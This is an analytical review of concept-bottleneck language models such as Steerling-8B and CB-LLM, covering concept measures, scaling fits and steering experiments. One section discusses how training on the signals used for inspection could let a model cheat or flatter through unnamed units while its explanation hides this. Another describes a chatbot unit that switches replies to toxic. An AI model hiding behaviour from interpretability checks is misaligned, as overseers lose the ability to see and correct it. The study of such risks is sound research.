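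The average rating rose slightly in mid-training, from 3.73 to 3.77, and reached 3.81 after instruction tuning. On the rating scale, a 4 means that the tokens mostly represent the concept, with a little noise, and a 3 means that many of them are off-topic. The typical concept therefore promotes mostly suitable words, but with an average of 3.77, a sizeable minority of concepts may not.

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that no training loss directly rewards this match, so it is evidence that the embeddings learned something beyond their training targets. This is true of pretraining, but in mid-training they added short phases that rewarded the model for producing a concept's typical words when they injected its embedding. The later scores are therefore less independent of the training targets, although the increase of 0.04 suggests that these phases had little effect.

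They also cite the human study of Atlas as support for using Mistral as the judge. That study supports the general method, but its participants did not rate the words that Steerling's embeddings promote, so it does not check these scores. Mistral also wrote most of the names it judges here, as was the case when it rated the labels.

The alignment score suits some concepts better than others. "Beekeeping" has typical words, but "sarcasm" and "step-by-step reasoning" can be expressed in almost any words, so their units could work well and still score low. A unit can also promote "hive" and "nectar" while being active in texts about something other than beekeeping. The score would not reveal this because it depends only on the embedding, not on the activation.

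### How the measures change with compute

Madsen and colleagues trained small autoregressive and masked diffusion models with the same list of concepts at four levels of compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. The concept loss, the independence loss, the concept layer's share and the alignment score all improved with compute in both families. We might have expected explanations to get worse as the networks grew, because a larger network has more ways to route information around its named concepts.

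They fitted each measure with a curve of the form

measure = *e* ± *A* × *C*^(−*β*)

where *C* is the compute and *e* is the value that the measure approaches with unlimited compute. For the concept layer's share in the diffusion models, *e* is 1 and *β* is 0.134. Since 10^(−0.134) is about 0.73, each tenfold increase in compute closes about 27% of the remaining gap to 1.

Compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation in each measure. A second fit, which treated the number of parameters and the amount of training text separately, explained between 62% and 94%. In this fit, increasing model size mainly improved the concept and independence losses, while adding text mainly improved the alignment score. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model has to train on less text, so no single model size is best for all the measures.

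The table compares Steerling-8B after mid-training with the predictions from the two fits to the diffusion models. It omits the independence loss, for which the predictions differed widely, and the concept loss, which both fits correctly predicted to be 0.002.

| Measure and fit | Predicted | Measured | Limit *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer's share, from compute | 0.915 | 0.876 | 1.00 |
| Concept layer's share, from size and text | 0.844 | 0.876 | 0.86 |
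| Alignment score, from compute | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.92 |
| Alignment score, from size and text | 3.97 | 3.77 | 5.00 |

The predictions are fairly close, but the limits show that the fits are of little use for predicting still larger models. In one fit, the concept layer eventually accounts for all of every logit, while in the other its share levels off at 0.86, slightly below what Steerling-8B has already reached. The fits also differ on whether the alignment score stops just below 4 or continues towards 5. Madsen and colleagues warn that several of these limits sit at the end of the possible range because the small models' results do not curve enough to locate them.

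The extrapolation is large. The small models used between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of about 31 times, and Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times more than the largest of them. Its training settings also differed, and the lower deletion rate for the residual during pretraining may partly explain why the model's share was lower than the fit to compute predicted.

Three of the four measures of Steerling-8B's concepts got worse later in pretraining, even though the model was still training on new text. The alignment score peaked near 4 in the first third of the run and then fell to 3.73, the concept loss rose slightly after an early drop, and the independence loss rose sharply near the end. The fourth measure, the concept layer's share, improved from 0.62 to 0.85. The changing masking and teacher-forcing schedules may have caused the declines, so they don't refute the trend across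 models that more training helps. They do show that more compute doesn't improve the concepts under every training schedule.

In their post on Guide Labs' earlier design, Ismail and colleagues reported that concept detection "stays flat across model sizes". This is compatible with the falling concept loss because they measured detection by AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks texts. If a model lowers the probability of every absent concept from 0.001 to 0.0001 without changing the ranking, its concept loss falls but its AUC stays the same. Larger models may therefore have become more confident that most concepts were absent without getting better at recognising the ones that were present.

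### Naming the unnamed units

The unnamed units supplied most of the gap between "draw" and "whistle", so an explanation of that choice has to include them. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes how to name them after training. The method is the first half of the alignment test, which multiplies a unit's embedding by the output layer's lists and finds the tokens with the highest results. If those tokens share an obvious theme, it becomes the unit's name.

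The company says it found thousands of recognisable concepts this way. One unit promotes British spellings, one promotes words for "you" in six languages, and another separates numbers written as words from numbers written as digits. Several of these concepts concern the form of the text, which Atlas labels cover less well than its subject. A model also needs this kind of information to choose between two words on the same topic.

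Guide Labs compared named concepts with unnamed units using a coherence score calculated from the model's own vectors. Most named concepts scored about 0.35 to 0.45 and most unnamed units about 0.20 to 0.30, with considerable overlap. A language model also rated how clear-cut each concept was on a scale from 0 to 10, and both groups scored about 7 to 8. These ratings are weaker evidence because the rater was given the assigned names along with the tokens, and a sensible name can make a loose group of words look more coherent.

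Guide Labs suggests that the lack of labels may cause the lower coherence. The compact form of the unnamed embeddings could also contribute, because mixtures of the same 256 vectors will often point in similar directions and promote overlapping sets of words.

The post also shows that randomly chosen directions in three ordinary language models promote words with no clear pattern. This is an easy comparison for Steerling's units, because researchers who study ordinary models would normally use a sparse autoencoder to find directions worth naming. The post does not compare the units with directions found that way.

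A name chosen from the words a unit promotes describes the unit's effect on the output. To find out what activates the unit, someone would still have to look at the texts in which it is active. A unit that promotes "colour" and "centre" might respond to British spelling earlier in the text or to British subjects such as cricket, and these would be different explanations of why the model wrote "colour".

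Some language models have no named units, so researchers identify each unit by inspection. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which all but the last two layers keep only their 64 largest values at each position and set the rest to zero. With so few active at once, individual units tend to specialise, and the team found one associated with the concept of work. The method needs no labels, and its readable units are inside the transformer instead of just before the output. But researchers cannot choose the model's concepts in advance, and the two ordinary layers at the end prevent them from splitting a logit exactly into contributions from these units.

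The restriction also reduced accuracy more than Takahashi and colleagues suggest when they describe the results as "largely on par" with an ordinary model. In the 24-layer version with 1,024 values per position, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 56.3% to 30.5%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Backpack language models, as Madsen and colleagues describe them, attach a set of "sense vectors", rather than named concepts, to each token. A reader has to work out what each vector represents, which is also the main disadvantage of naming units afterwards.

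### Can training on labels create empty explanations?

The sceptical LessWrong post about Steerling's release objects to the concept loss as an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. If a company checks a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating and then trains the model to show none, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it, and the check will no longer reveal the cheating. The post suggests that the concept loss could similarly leave Steerling with concepts that look convincing but have no causal effect.

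The comparison is only partly fair. Steerling's concept loss rewards the "beekeeping" unit for being active in texts about beekeeping and inactive in others. The labels describe the text and do not specify which concepts the model should use, so the loss does not reward the model for hiding anything. Madsen and colleagues suggest, however, that future training could reward a model for the concepts it uses to make decisions, which would be much closer to the forbidden technique. If training penalised a "flattery" unit whenever it was active, the model could still flatter people through its unnamed units, and flattery would no longer appear in the explanation.

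A concept can also have an accurate label but little causal effect without any pressure to hide it, as in the version of CB-LLM without adversarial training. A user would not notice this from the activations alone. The contributions are more informative, because a unit with no weight on any token contributes zero to every logit, however active it is.

Human ratings cannot settle the objection that training might produce convincing explanations of the wrong kind, because they measure whether an explanation is convincing. Sun and colleagues, for example, showed crowd workers the top contributing concepts from two classifiers and asked which explanation was better.

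Madsen and colleagues deal with the objection by separating two requirements. An explanation is causally faithful if its variables are part of the computation and it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes them. They write the second condition as

|actual change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ *ξ*

where *ξ* is the largest error they allow and the bars remove any minus sign. They also require the changes to be of a kind that the model met in training. An explanation is semantically faithful if the names describe the variables correctly and the variables account for enough of the prediction. Leakage breaks the second requirement but not the first.

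Steerling splits the logit exactly, so it meets the condition with *ξ* = 0 from the concept layer to the logit. Any concept with a nonzero contribution therefore has a causal effect on the logit, contrary to the claim that the concepts have none.

The evidence that a unit's name is accurate is the AUC, the alignment score and the quality of the labels, not the arithmetic. All three are reasonably good on average but uncertain for any particular concept. A user who relies on one concept, such as medical advice, would need to test its unit on new texts.

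It also does not show how the transformer produced the activation. The lower layers might have detected a sports report and used this to predict "draw", or they might have predicted "draw" from a memorised phrase and then activated the "sport" unit as a result. The contribution would be 2.0 in both cases, but the topic was a reason for the word only in the first. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change values inside the transformer and see whether the activation and the word change together, as they would with an ordinary language model. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that the entire model is understandable to people.

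## Steering by overwriting concept activations

The simplest way to steer a concept-bottleneck model is to replace the activations of its named concepts with numbers of the user's choosing. In CB-LLM, this adds one step to the writing of each token:

1. The transformer computes the hidden state from the text so far.
2. The named and unnamed units compute their activations.
3. The program overwrites the named activations with the user's numbers and leaves the unnamed ones alone.
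4. The output layer computes the logits as usual, and the program draws a token and adds it to the text.

Suppose the concept "sport" has a weight of 0.03 for "victory" and 0 for "merger". Raising its activation from 0 to 100 adds 3.0 to the logit for "victory", which makes "victory" about 20 times as likely relative to "merger". This produces text about sport only if the concept's large weights are on words related to sport. Sun and colleagues list the ten tokens with the largest weights for each concept, leaving out tokens without a clear meaning, and find that the listed tokens closely fit the concepts' names.

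Overwriting a concept activation affects the transformer only through the words it puts into the text. Once "victory" is in a story, the transformer treats it like any other word and may continue the subject without further steering. A steered text therefore reflects both the repeated change to the logits and the model's tendency to continue a subject already in the text.

Setting a concept's activation to zero removes its contribution. When Sun and colleagues disabled "overpriced" in their review classifier, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model labeled 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly calling something overpriced. For "unappetizing food", the figures were 313 of 370 reviews (85%). Most of the changes were therefore in reviews that expressed the disabled concept, but the "overpriced" unit also seems to have affected several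 hundred reviews that were not clearly about price.

### CB-LLM's steering test

Sun and colleagues tested the generator without a prompt, so each text began with only the start-of-document marker. They set the target concept's activation to 100 and all the others to 0, and generated several 100-token texts for each class. They scored steerability using RoBERTa, a smaller language model they had fine-tuned as a classifier.

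They repeated the experiment with two other base models. The table shows these results alongside the earlier Llama-3-8B scores and gives the scores rescaled for chance in brackets.

| Dataset | Classes | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 0.82 (0.64) | 0.86 (0.72) | 0.82 (0.64) |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.95 (0.90) | 0.93 (0.86) | 0.83 (0.66) |
| AG News | 4 | 0.85 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.87) | 0.62 (0.49) |
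| DBpedia | 14 | 0.76 (0.74) | 0.89 (0.88) | 0.85 (0.84) |

If some texts follow the intervention and the rest fall into a class at random, the rescaled score is the share that follow it. On SST2, 64% of the Llama-3 texts would follow the intervention, and half of the other 36% would match the target by chance, giving the score of 0.82. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes, chance matches would add only about 2 percentage points. The score of 0.76 on DBpedia is therefore evidence of more control than the 0.82 on SST2.

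Interventions on AG News worked only about half the time in the Mistral version, although its named units classified topics about as accurately as the Llama-2 version's (94.3% and 94.4%). An activation of 100 may have less effect there. If the Mistral version's concept weights are half as large, the same activation adds half as much to each logit. Its unnamed units may also have kept more information about the topic. Trying several activation values would help distinguish these explanations.

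The judge's ordinary mistakes probably account for few of the failures. RoBERTa classifiers that Sun and colleagues fine-tuned for a different comparison labelled between 94.6% and 99.2% of real texts correctly, depending on the dataset. But a steered text may be unlike anything in the judge's training data. The team's model repository (cesun, *cbllm-generation*) includes a classifier file named after SST2, which suggests they trained the judge on the same data as the generator. Such a judge learns which words distinguish the classes, and the concept units learn to promote many of the same words. It might well label a text that kept repeating "team" and "goal" as sport. A judge limited to the four news topics would also have to assign one of them to an unrelated text, such as a recipe.

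Human readers could catch both kinds of mistake, but Sun and colleagues relied on RoBERTa for the steered texts.

The empty prompt also made steering easier than it would be for most users, whose own text sets a topic that the unnamed units can keep in the output. Some users may want a weaker effect, such as a business story with a few sporting comparisons. A concept's contribution to each logit is proportional to its activation, so lowering "sport" from 100 to 50 would halve that contribution. It would not necessarily halve the amount of sport in the text, because one early sporting word can lead to others. Sun and colleagues compared only full strength with zero, so the effect of intermediate settings can't be judged from their scores. They also couldn't test subjects such as football, which have no units.

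### Is 100 a normal activation?

Inactive concepts have an activation of zero, but it is less clear whether an activation of 100 ever occurs in ordinary text. Sun and colleagues do not report the range of activations in training, and we cannot tell from the losses either.

In the news model, an activation of 10 for "sport" and 0 for the other three topics already gives "sport" a probability above 0.999, so a higher value would barely reduce the concept loss. The elastic-net penalty could still push the real activations well above 10, because it applies to the concept weights but not to the activations. The model can reduce the penalty by making a weight ten times smaller and the activation ten times larger, which leaves the concept's contribution unchanged.

 

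If "sport" had a weight of 0.5 for "goal", as in the example used to introduce CB-LLM, an activation of 100 would add 50 to that word's logit, and the model would write little except its highest-weighted words. The steered news texts stayed reasonably fluent, so the real differences between weights are probably closer to 0.03. At that size, an activation of 100 adds 3.0 to a word's logit, but an activation of 5 adds only 0.15, which raises the word's odds by about 16%.

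How well the steering test supports the model's explanations therefore depends on the unit's normal activation range. If sports reports typically produce activations near 100, the unit also strongly influences ordinary text. If they typically produce activations near 5, steering works by making the unit 20 times as active as usual, and "sport" may have little effect on the words the model chooses without steering.

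Other researchers take the replacement value from the data. In their image classifiers, Koh and colleagues set a concept's score to the 95th percentile of its training scores when the concept was present and to the 5th when it was absent. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of concept bottleneck models, does the same for one of the models it compares. For units in ordinary language models, *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the 99th and 1st percentiles of each unit's responses. The same approach would work for CB-LLM. One could record the activation of "sport" across the sports stories in the training data and steer with the 95th percentile instead of 100.

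Percentiles keep the replacement value within the normal range, but the choice of percentile is arbitrary. Koh and colleagues suspected that this arbitrary choice made their corrections less effective. Corrections worked better in a version that passed concept values between 0 and 1 to the final classifier, where the replacement could be 0 or 1.

Overwriting a concept can also do harm whatever value it is set to. *Measuring What Matters* tested this by repeating its interventions with the answers the model had already given. In one type of model, an intervention replaces a concept's vector with a standard vector for "present" or "absent". When the concepts were written by a language model, the repeated interventions lowered this type's accuracy on the affected images by 5.1%, even though they changed no answers. Interventions that supplied the correct answers lowered it by 3.7%. A similar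 test of CB-LLM would hold "sport" at its usual level while the model continued a sports report, and compare the result with an ordinary continuation.

Values outside the normal range can ruin a text. Bing and Shao found that texts repeated themselves or drifted off the subject when their concept codes lay three to seven times farther from the training data than codes that worked. These codes enter every layer of the transformer, so the disturbance can grow from one layer to the next. In CB-LLM, the overwritten activation passes through only one linear layer, which may be why setting it to 100 still gives usable text.

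### A chatbot with a switch for toxic replies

Sun and colleagues built their chatbot by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the combined ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat datasets. The chatbot has two named units for the user's query and two for the reply.

On the test set, the chatbot detected toxic queries with an accuracy of 0.9996, or about four mistakes in 10,000. Accuracy this high may mean that the queries were easy to tell apart. If most of the harmful queries came from one dataset and most of the benign ones from the other, a unit could do well by recognising each dataset's style. Queries from a third source, including politely worded harmful requests, would better test whether the unit detects harm.

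The steerability score for the replies was 0.9137, so roughly one reply in twelve did not match the setting. The score does not separate benign replies given when someone asked for toxic ones, which are harmless, from toxic replies given with the benign unit switched on, which the control should prevent. If half of the test used each setting and all the failures were toxic replies, about 17% of the replies under the benign setting would have been toxic.

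Detecting a harmful query does not by itself change the reply. An operator could add a rule that switches on the benign-reply unit whenever the harmful-query unit is active. Because the units are separate, the operator could instead keep the benign-reply unit on for every query and use detection only for record-keeping.

The same control can also make replies more toxic. On their project page, Sun and colleagues describe the choice between benign and toxic replies as a way to reduce toxicity. In their conference slides, they demonstrate the toxic setting, with a note that they do not want models to produce harmful content. A company that runs the chatbot on its own servers can keep this control from its users, but anyone with a copy of the model can keep the toxic unit switched on.

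Another drawback of the toxic unit is that the model has to train on toxic replies to learn which words the unit should promote. A developer who wants only safe replies may do better to leave toxic examples out of the training data, even though the chatbot then has no unit for switching between toxic and safe replies.

### Changing a protein's properties

An intervention in CB-pLM starts from an existing protein. To raise its aromaticity, for example, the user masks a small part of the sequence, and the model predicts the protein's 718 concept values from what remains. The program replaces the predicted aromaticity with a higher value and leaves the other 717 values unchanged. The model then fills in the masked positions as usual.

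The number of masked positions limits how far a property can move. The protein described earlier has 12 aromatic amino acids among 150, which gives an aromaticity of 0.08. If the user masks eight other positions and the model fills them all with aromatic amino acids, the value rises to 20/150, or 0.13. No setting of the concept could raise it further. To lower the aromaticity, the user would have to mask some of the 12 aromatic positions.

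The intervention closely resembles training, when the output layer always receives true concept values. Those values are scaled from 0 to 1, so setting a concept to 1 stays within the layer's training range. It is uncertain whether the same holds for CB-LLM, which sets a concept to 100. The combination of values may still be unusual, because the other concepts keep the values predicted for the original protein.

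Ismail and colleagues compared CB-pLM with conditional language models, which receive the desired property values as an extra input. They report that CB-pLM changed the requested properties three times as much. One likely reason is that a conditional model can learn to ignore the extra input. During training, the value always agrees with the rest of the protein, so the network can often infer it from the visible amino acids. In CB-pLM, the value directly changes the logits through a linear layer.

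Ismail and colleagues describe this as precise control, but a larger change is not always more accurate. If a user wants to raise aromaticity by 0.02, a conditional model that raises it by 0.01 and a CB-pLM that raises it by 0.03 miss the target by the same amount. The average distance from the requested value would measure precision more directly.

The check on each new protein is much more reliable than RoBERTa's classification of a news story. Biopython calculates aromaticity by counting three kinds of amino acid, including tryptophan, so adding tryptophan always raises the true value. Adding "goal" to a text may raise a classifier's score for sport without making it a sports report. Aromaticity also has an agreed definition, whereas people may disagree about whether a story on a football club's debts belongs under sport or business.

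This advantage applies only to the 14 calculated properties, and calculating them cannot show whether the new protein folds properly or still functions. Ismail and colleagues chose proteins partly because laboratory experiments and experts can test such things.

A user can also overwrite several concepts at once, and their contributions to each logit add up. However, the properties may conflict. For example, all three aromatic amino acids are heavier than average, so a request for more aromaticity conflicts with one for a lower molecular weight. The model can satisfy both only by replacing other heavy amino acids with light ones at the masked positions. Biopython can measure both properties in the result, so a user can check which request the model met.

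## Steering by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state

Madsen and colleagues steer Steerling by adding the target concept's embedding to the transformer's hidden state at several layers. Each later layer then computes with the changed values, whereas interventions in CB-LLM act just before the output.

### Setting the strength

The method has three steps:

1. Divide the concept's embedding by its length, which gives a direction *e* of length 1. For instance, the embedding (3, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
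2. Multiply *e* by a steering strength *γ*.
3. Add the result to the hidden state at every masked position, at a chosen layer and at every layer after it.

For each of these layers *ℓ*:

new *h*ℓ = *h*ℓ + *γe*

The program leaves the hidden state unchanged at positions that hold the prompt or words already filled in, so it changes fewer positions as the model completes a block. *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a company post (Nguyen, 2026), describes this as a way to preserve the quality of the text.

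The same strength affects some concepts more than others, because their directions line up differently with the output layer. Madsen and colleagues correct for this with the concept's peak, the largest dot product of *e* with any token's list in the output layer. They choose a target shift *τ* for all concepts and set

*γ* = *τ* / peak

If "beekeeping" has a peak of 0.5 at the token "hive" and the target is 5, the strength is 5 / 0.5 = 10. Adding 10*e* just before the output layer would raise the logit for "hive" by 5 and multiply its odds by about 148. A concept with a peak of 0.25 needs a strength of 20 for the same effect.

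The calibration equalises only the logit increase of each concept's most affected token. If that token is "nectar" for the "beekeeping" direction, with a dot product of 0.4, its logit rises by 4. Another concept might have the same peak but a dot product of only 0.05 for its second most affected token. That token's logit would rise by only 0.5, so steering towards the concept would mostly promote a single word.

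The target also applies to a single addition at the last step, but Steerling adds the direction at several layers. If four additions all reached the output unchanged, the logit for "hive" would rise by 20 instead of 5. The layers in between transform the additions, so the actual shift could be larger or smaller than the target.

Madsen and colleagues see an advantage over steering in ordinary models, where researchers have to estimate a concept's direction after training. Steerling's direction is a parameter that the model already uses, but only in the concept layer, after the last transformer layer. Nothing in pretraining gives the "beekeeping" embedding the same meaning at earlier layers, so researchers have to test whether those layers respond to it properly.

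### Suppressing a concept

To remove a concept from the text, Madsen and colleagues both inject its direction with a negative strength and lower the logits of the words it promotes.

Subtracting the concept's effect from every logit could promote unrelated words. Suppose the concept is "academic and commercial publishing", and its direction has a dot product of +2 with "paperback" and −1 with "breakpoints". Subtraction lowers the logit for "paperback" by 2 but raises the logit for "breakpoints" by 1. The odds of "breakpoints" against a word whose logit is unchanged are then 2.7 times as high, even though "breakpoints" has nothing to do with the request. Madsen and colleagues found that plain subtraction did promote "breakpoints" and "problem" for this concept.

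Their solution is to apply a ReLU to the dot products before subtracting:

new logit(*y*) = logit(*y*) − *s* × ReLU(*e* · *w*(*y*))

With a suppression strength *s* of 1, the two tokens change as follows.

| Token | Dot product | Change with plain subtraction | Change with the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paperback" | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| "breakpoints" | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The ReLU applies only to this second operation. The negative injection has no ReLU, so at the last layer it still raises the logit for "breakpoints". The combined method should reduce the problem but may not eliminate it.

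The subtraction is also the same in every context. Suppressing "sport" makes "goal" less likely in a business plan, even if the "sport" unit is inactive there. Nguyen describes a more selective method that sets the concept's activation to zero, which removes only that concept's contribution. This method has no effect on the business plan if the "sport" unit is inactive, but it cannot stop unnamed units from promoting sports words.

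### The first test

Madsen and colleagues first tested steering on a late pretraining checkpoint, using a protocol adapted from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They chose 72 concepts at random and generated 128-token texts from a fixed prompt under three conditions. They left the model unchanged in the first, put the concept's name and description before the prompt in the second, and added the concept's direction to the hidden state in the third.

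Mistral then gave each text two scores from 0 to 2. The concept score is 2 if the text clearly expresses the concept with several explicit details, and 1 if the evidence is weak. The quality score measures fluency and coherence. The harmonic mean combines them:

harmonic mean = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

It is low when either score is low, so a method cannot do well by producing gibberish full of the right words.

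| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse text. Most of the quality gap came from prompting, which raised quality by 0.48, while steering lowered it by only 0.14. Prompting may have helped because a description of a subject gave the model something coherent to write about.

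The choice of prompt seems to matter a great deal. In Nguyen's earlier test, which used 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. The test did not compare steering with prompting.

Madsen and colleagues also found that, for about a third of the concepts, injecting the direction at any strength left the concept's own unit close to zero throughout the text.

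Such a unit would make the explanation misleading. The output layer receives the full hidden state, including the injected direction, whether or not the unit responds. If injection raises the logit for "hive" by 5 while the "beekeeping" unit has an activation of zero, the explanation attributes the increase to other units or the residual, even though the user caused it by steering towards beekeeping.

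Madsen and colleagues attribute both the poor quality and the inactive units to the absence of injected directions in pretraining, which meant the later layers had not learned to handle the resulting hidden states. This is plausible, but it cannot fully explain the inactive units, because pretraining lacked injections for every concept and two thirds of them still responded. The team says that the failures affected less frequent concepts, which suggests that having few labelled examples also mattered.

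### Training the model to respond

To correct this, Madsen and colleagues added injections to mid-training. Pretraining labels cover whole chunks, but injections happen at particular tokens, so they prepared a dataset of about 400 million tokens, each with its own concept labels. During a steering phase, the program injects a concept's direction at the masked positions labeled with that concept.

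Two losses then apply at these positions. The respond loss trains the concept's unit to become active:

respond loss = −ln *k*

where *k* is the concept's activation. An activation of 0.02 gives a loss of 3.9, and an activation of 0.9 gives 0.1.

The express loss trains the model to use the concept's typical words. These are the tokens with the highest lift, the measure that the team also used to list words for the human study of Atlas. If *P* is the total probability that the model gives to these tokens,

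express loss = −ln *P*

Suppose the typical words for "beekeeping" are "hive", "nectar" and "swarm", with probabilities of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. These probabilities add up to 0.20, so the loss is 1.6. If training raises the total to 0.50, the loss falls to 0.7.

The ordinary token loss stays on, with the same weight as each new loss, to keep the text coherent. The program switches off the concept, reconstruction and independence losses during these phases.

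Mid-training began with 100 ordinary steps, followed by four steering phases of 90 steps each. Each phase was one pass through the 400 million tokens, so together the phases made up about 1% of mid-training's 150 billion tokens. Madsen and colleagues ran them early to leave the rest of the run for general abilities.

They tested the phases by running a shorter, 10-billion-token version of mid-training, once with the phases and once without. The table compares these runs with the models before and after full mid-training.

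| Model | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short run without steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short run with steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| After full mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

The phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.088 to 1.189 and left general benchmark scores almost unchanged. Most of the gain came from quality, which rose by 0.150, while the concept score rose by only 0.036. Ordinary mid-training had already raised the concept score by 0.136 without any injections.

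These results support only part of the diagnosis. Not having been trained with injections seems to explain much of the model's poor quality, but not why the concepts were weakly expressed. Madsen and colleagues report that the model trained with injections activates the target concept after a single injection at a strength of 1, as the respond loss trains it to do. They do not report how many of the 72 concepts still fail to activate.

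The final model scored lower than the short run because its quality was lower, at 1.064 compared with 1.139. It trained for much longer after the last steering phase, so some of the benefit may have faded. It also trained on a different data mixture with more code. A full-length run without steering phases would show how much of their effect remained at the end. The team left the steering losses out of instruction tuning and reports no steering scores for the model after that stage.

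The harmonic means above combine the average concept score with the average quality score, which can hide failures in individual texts. Suppose one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, so their harmonic mean is 1, even though each text fails on one of the two scores. Calculating the harmonic mean for each text and then averaging the results gives 0. By this stricter measure, Steerling improved from 0.843 after pretraining to 0.963 after mid-training.

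### Discussing a concept or naming it

The express loss rewards a concept's typical words even where another word would be better. For example, when "frame" is masked in "She lifted the frame to check the brood" and labelled "beekeeping", the token loss rewards "frame", but the express loss rewards only "hive", "nectar" and "swarm".

If both losses counted equally at this position and nothing else mattered, the total would be lowest when "frame" had a probability of 0.5 and the three typical words shared the other 0.5. The model would then write a beekeeping word that does not fit the sentence half the time. The express loss may count for more than the token loss here, because it averages over only the injected positions, while the token loss averages over all masked positions.

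The scores are some evidence that the model did not learn to scatter words typical of a concept through the text, since quality improved with the steering phases and Mistral was instructed to judge a concept by meaning, not by the exact words of its label. But a fluent passage with several details about hives and nectar could score 2 even if it says nothing correct or useful about beekeeping.

The short runs cannot settle the question, because the phases added both losses together. A third run with only the respond loss would show what the express loss contributes. Researchers could also replace a concept's typical words with neutral ones before scoring the texts. A sharp drop in the concept score would suggest that the model was mostly naming the concept, while a steady score would suggest that the rest of the text expressed it too.

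Concepts with few typical words, such as "sarcasm", would be a harder test, because the express loss may reward whatever words happened to be common in the labelled texts.

### Steering compared with prompting

After mid-training, steering Steerling gives a harmonic mean of 1.148, close to the 1.156 for prompting, but Madsen and colleagues report the prompting score only for the checkpoint before mid-training. Mid-training improved the model on every general benchmark they tested, so it probably also improved its response to prompts. These scores therefore do not show that steering has caught up with prompting.

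The comparison also favours steering because neither checkpoint was instruction-tuned. Prompting could only work by placing the concept's name and description before the text, so that the model might continue on that subject. An instruction-tuned model could follow a direct request to write about beekeeping.

Wu and colleagues tested such models in AxBench, using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They gave the model 10 ordinary instructions for each of 500 concepts. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, addressing the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For the steering methods, they used half of each concept's instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to measure the score.

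The table gives average results for five methods. It also shows how well each method detects the concept in existing text, as an AUC.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 92.9% | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 93.8% | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 94.2% | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 69.5% | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 94.0% | 0.098 |

Difference in means computes a concept's direction by subtracting the average hidden state of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains a single direction for both detection and steering. The probe detected concepts about as well as ReFT-r1 but had less than a fifth of its steering score. CB-LLM without adversarial training also detected concepts well but steered poorly.

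These scores are not comparable with Steerling's, because Madsen and colleagues left out the score for addressing the instruction. Leaving it out probably raises Steerling's scores, since stronger steering made responses less relevant to the instruction in every method that Wu and colleagues used for steering. A Steerling text that abandoned its prompt to talk about bees would lose some quality points for doing so, but no separate score for addressing the instruction would lower its result further.

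All of the steering methods in AxBench work on ordinary models, which contradicts the claim by Madsen and colleagues that control without prompts is "not possible in other existing models". Steerling adds a ready-made list of named directions.

Later, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) nearly tripled the AxBench scores of sparse autoencoders by choosing directions for their effect on the output. Most directions either responded to a concept in the input or promoted it in the output, but not both. Steerling's respond and express losses train these two properties together.

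Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched autoencoder directions to tags that people had given forum posts. With these better labels, steering performed almost as well as one of AxBench's fine-tuning methods but worse than prompting. They also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some texts that matched the target topic, so some apparent failures may be judging errors.

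One reason for prompting's advantage may be that its effect varies from word to word. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared a model's internal values with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a steering method to choose a strength for each token, and its results compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Steerling adds the same amount at every masked position, including those to be filled by "the" or a comma.

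Stronger steering still has side effects that AxBench does not measure. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety and bias. Every method that changed internal values and expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. On the larger model, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.30 points but lowered performance on the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale.

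Unlike prompting, steering has an adjustable strength. Yang and colleagues found that steering could express concepts very strongly if the user accepted the side effects. They did not test a concept-bottleneck model, so Steerling's training with injections may give it a better balance between concept strength and side effects. Checking this would require running the same side-effect tests on the final Steerling model, with prompting as a comparison.

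### Company demonstrations of removing content

Guide Labs, which built the model, has also published demonstrations of steering away from unwanted subjects. It chose the examples itself and described them in less detail than the tests above.

In Nguyen's example, a tenant's landlord will not return a deposit. Without intervention, the model continues with advice about lawyers and mediation. Nguyen suppresses the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" to stop the model from discussing this subject. Suppression may not be enough on its own, because the tenant still needs a relevant answer.

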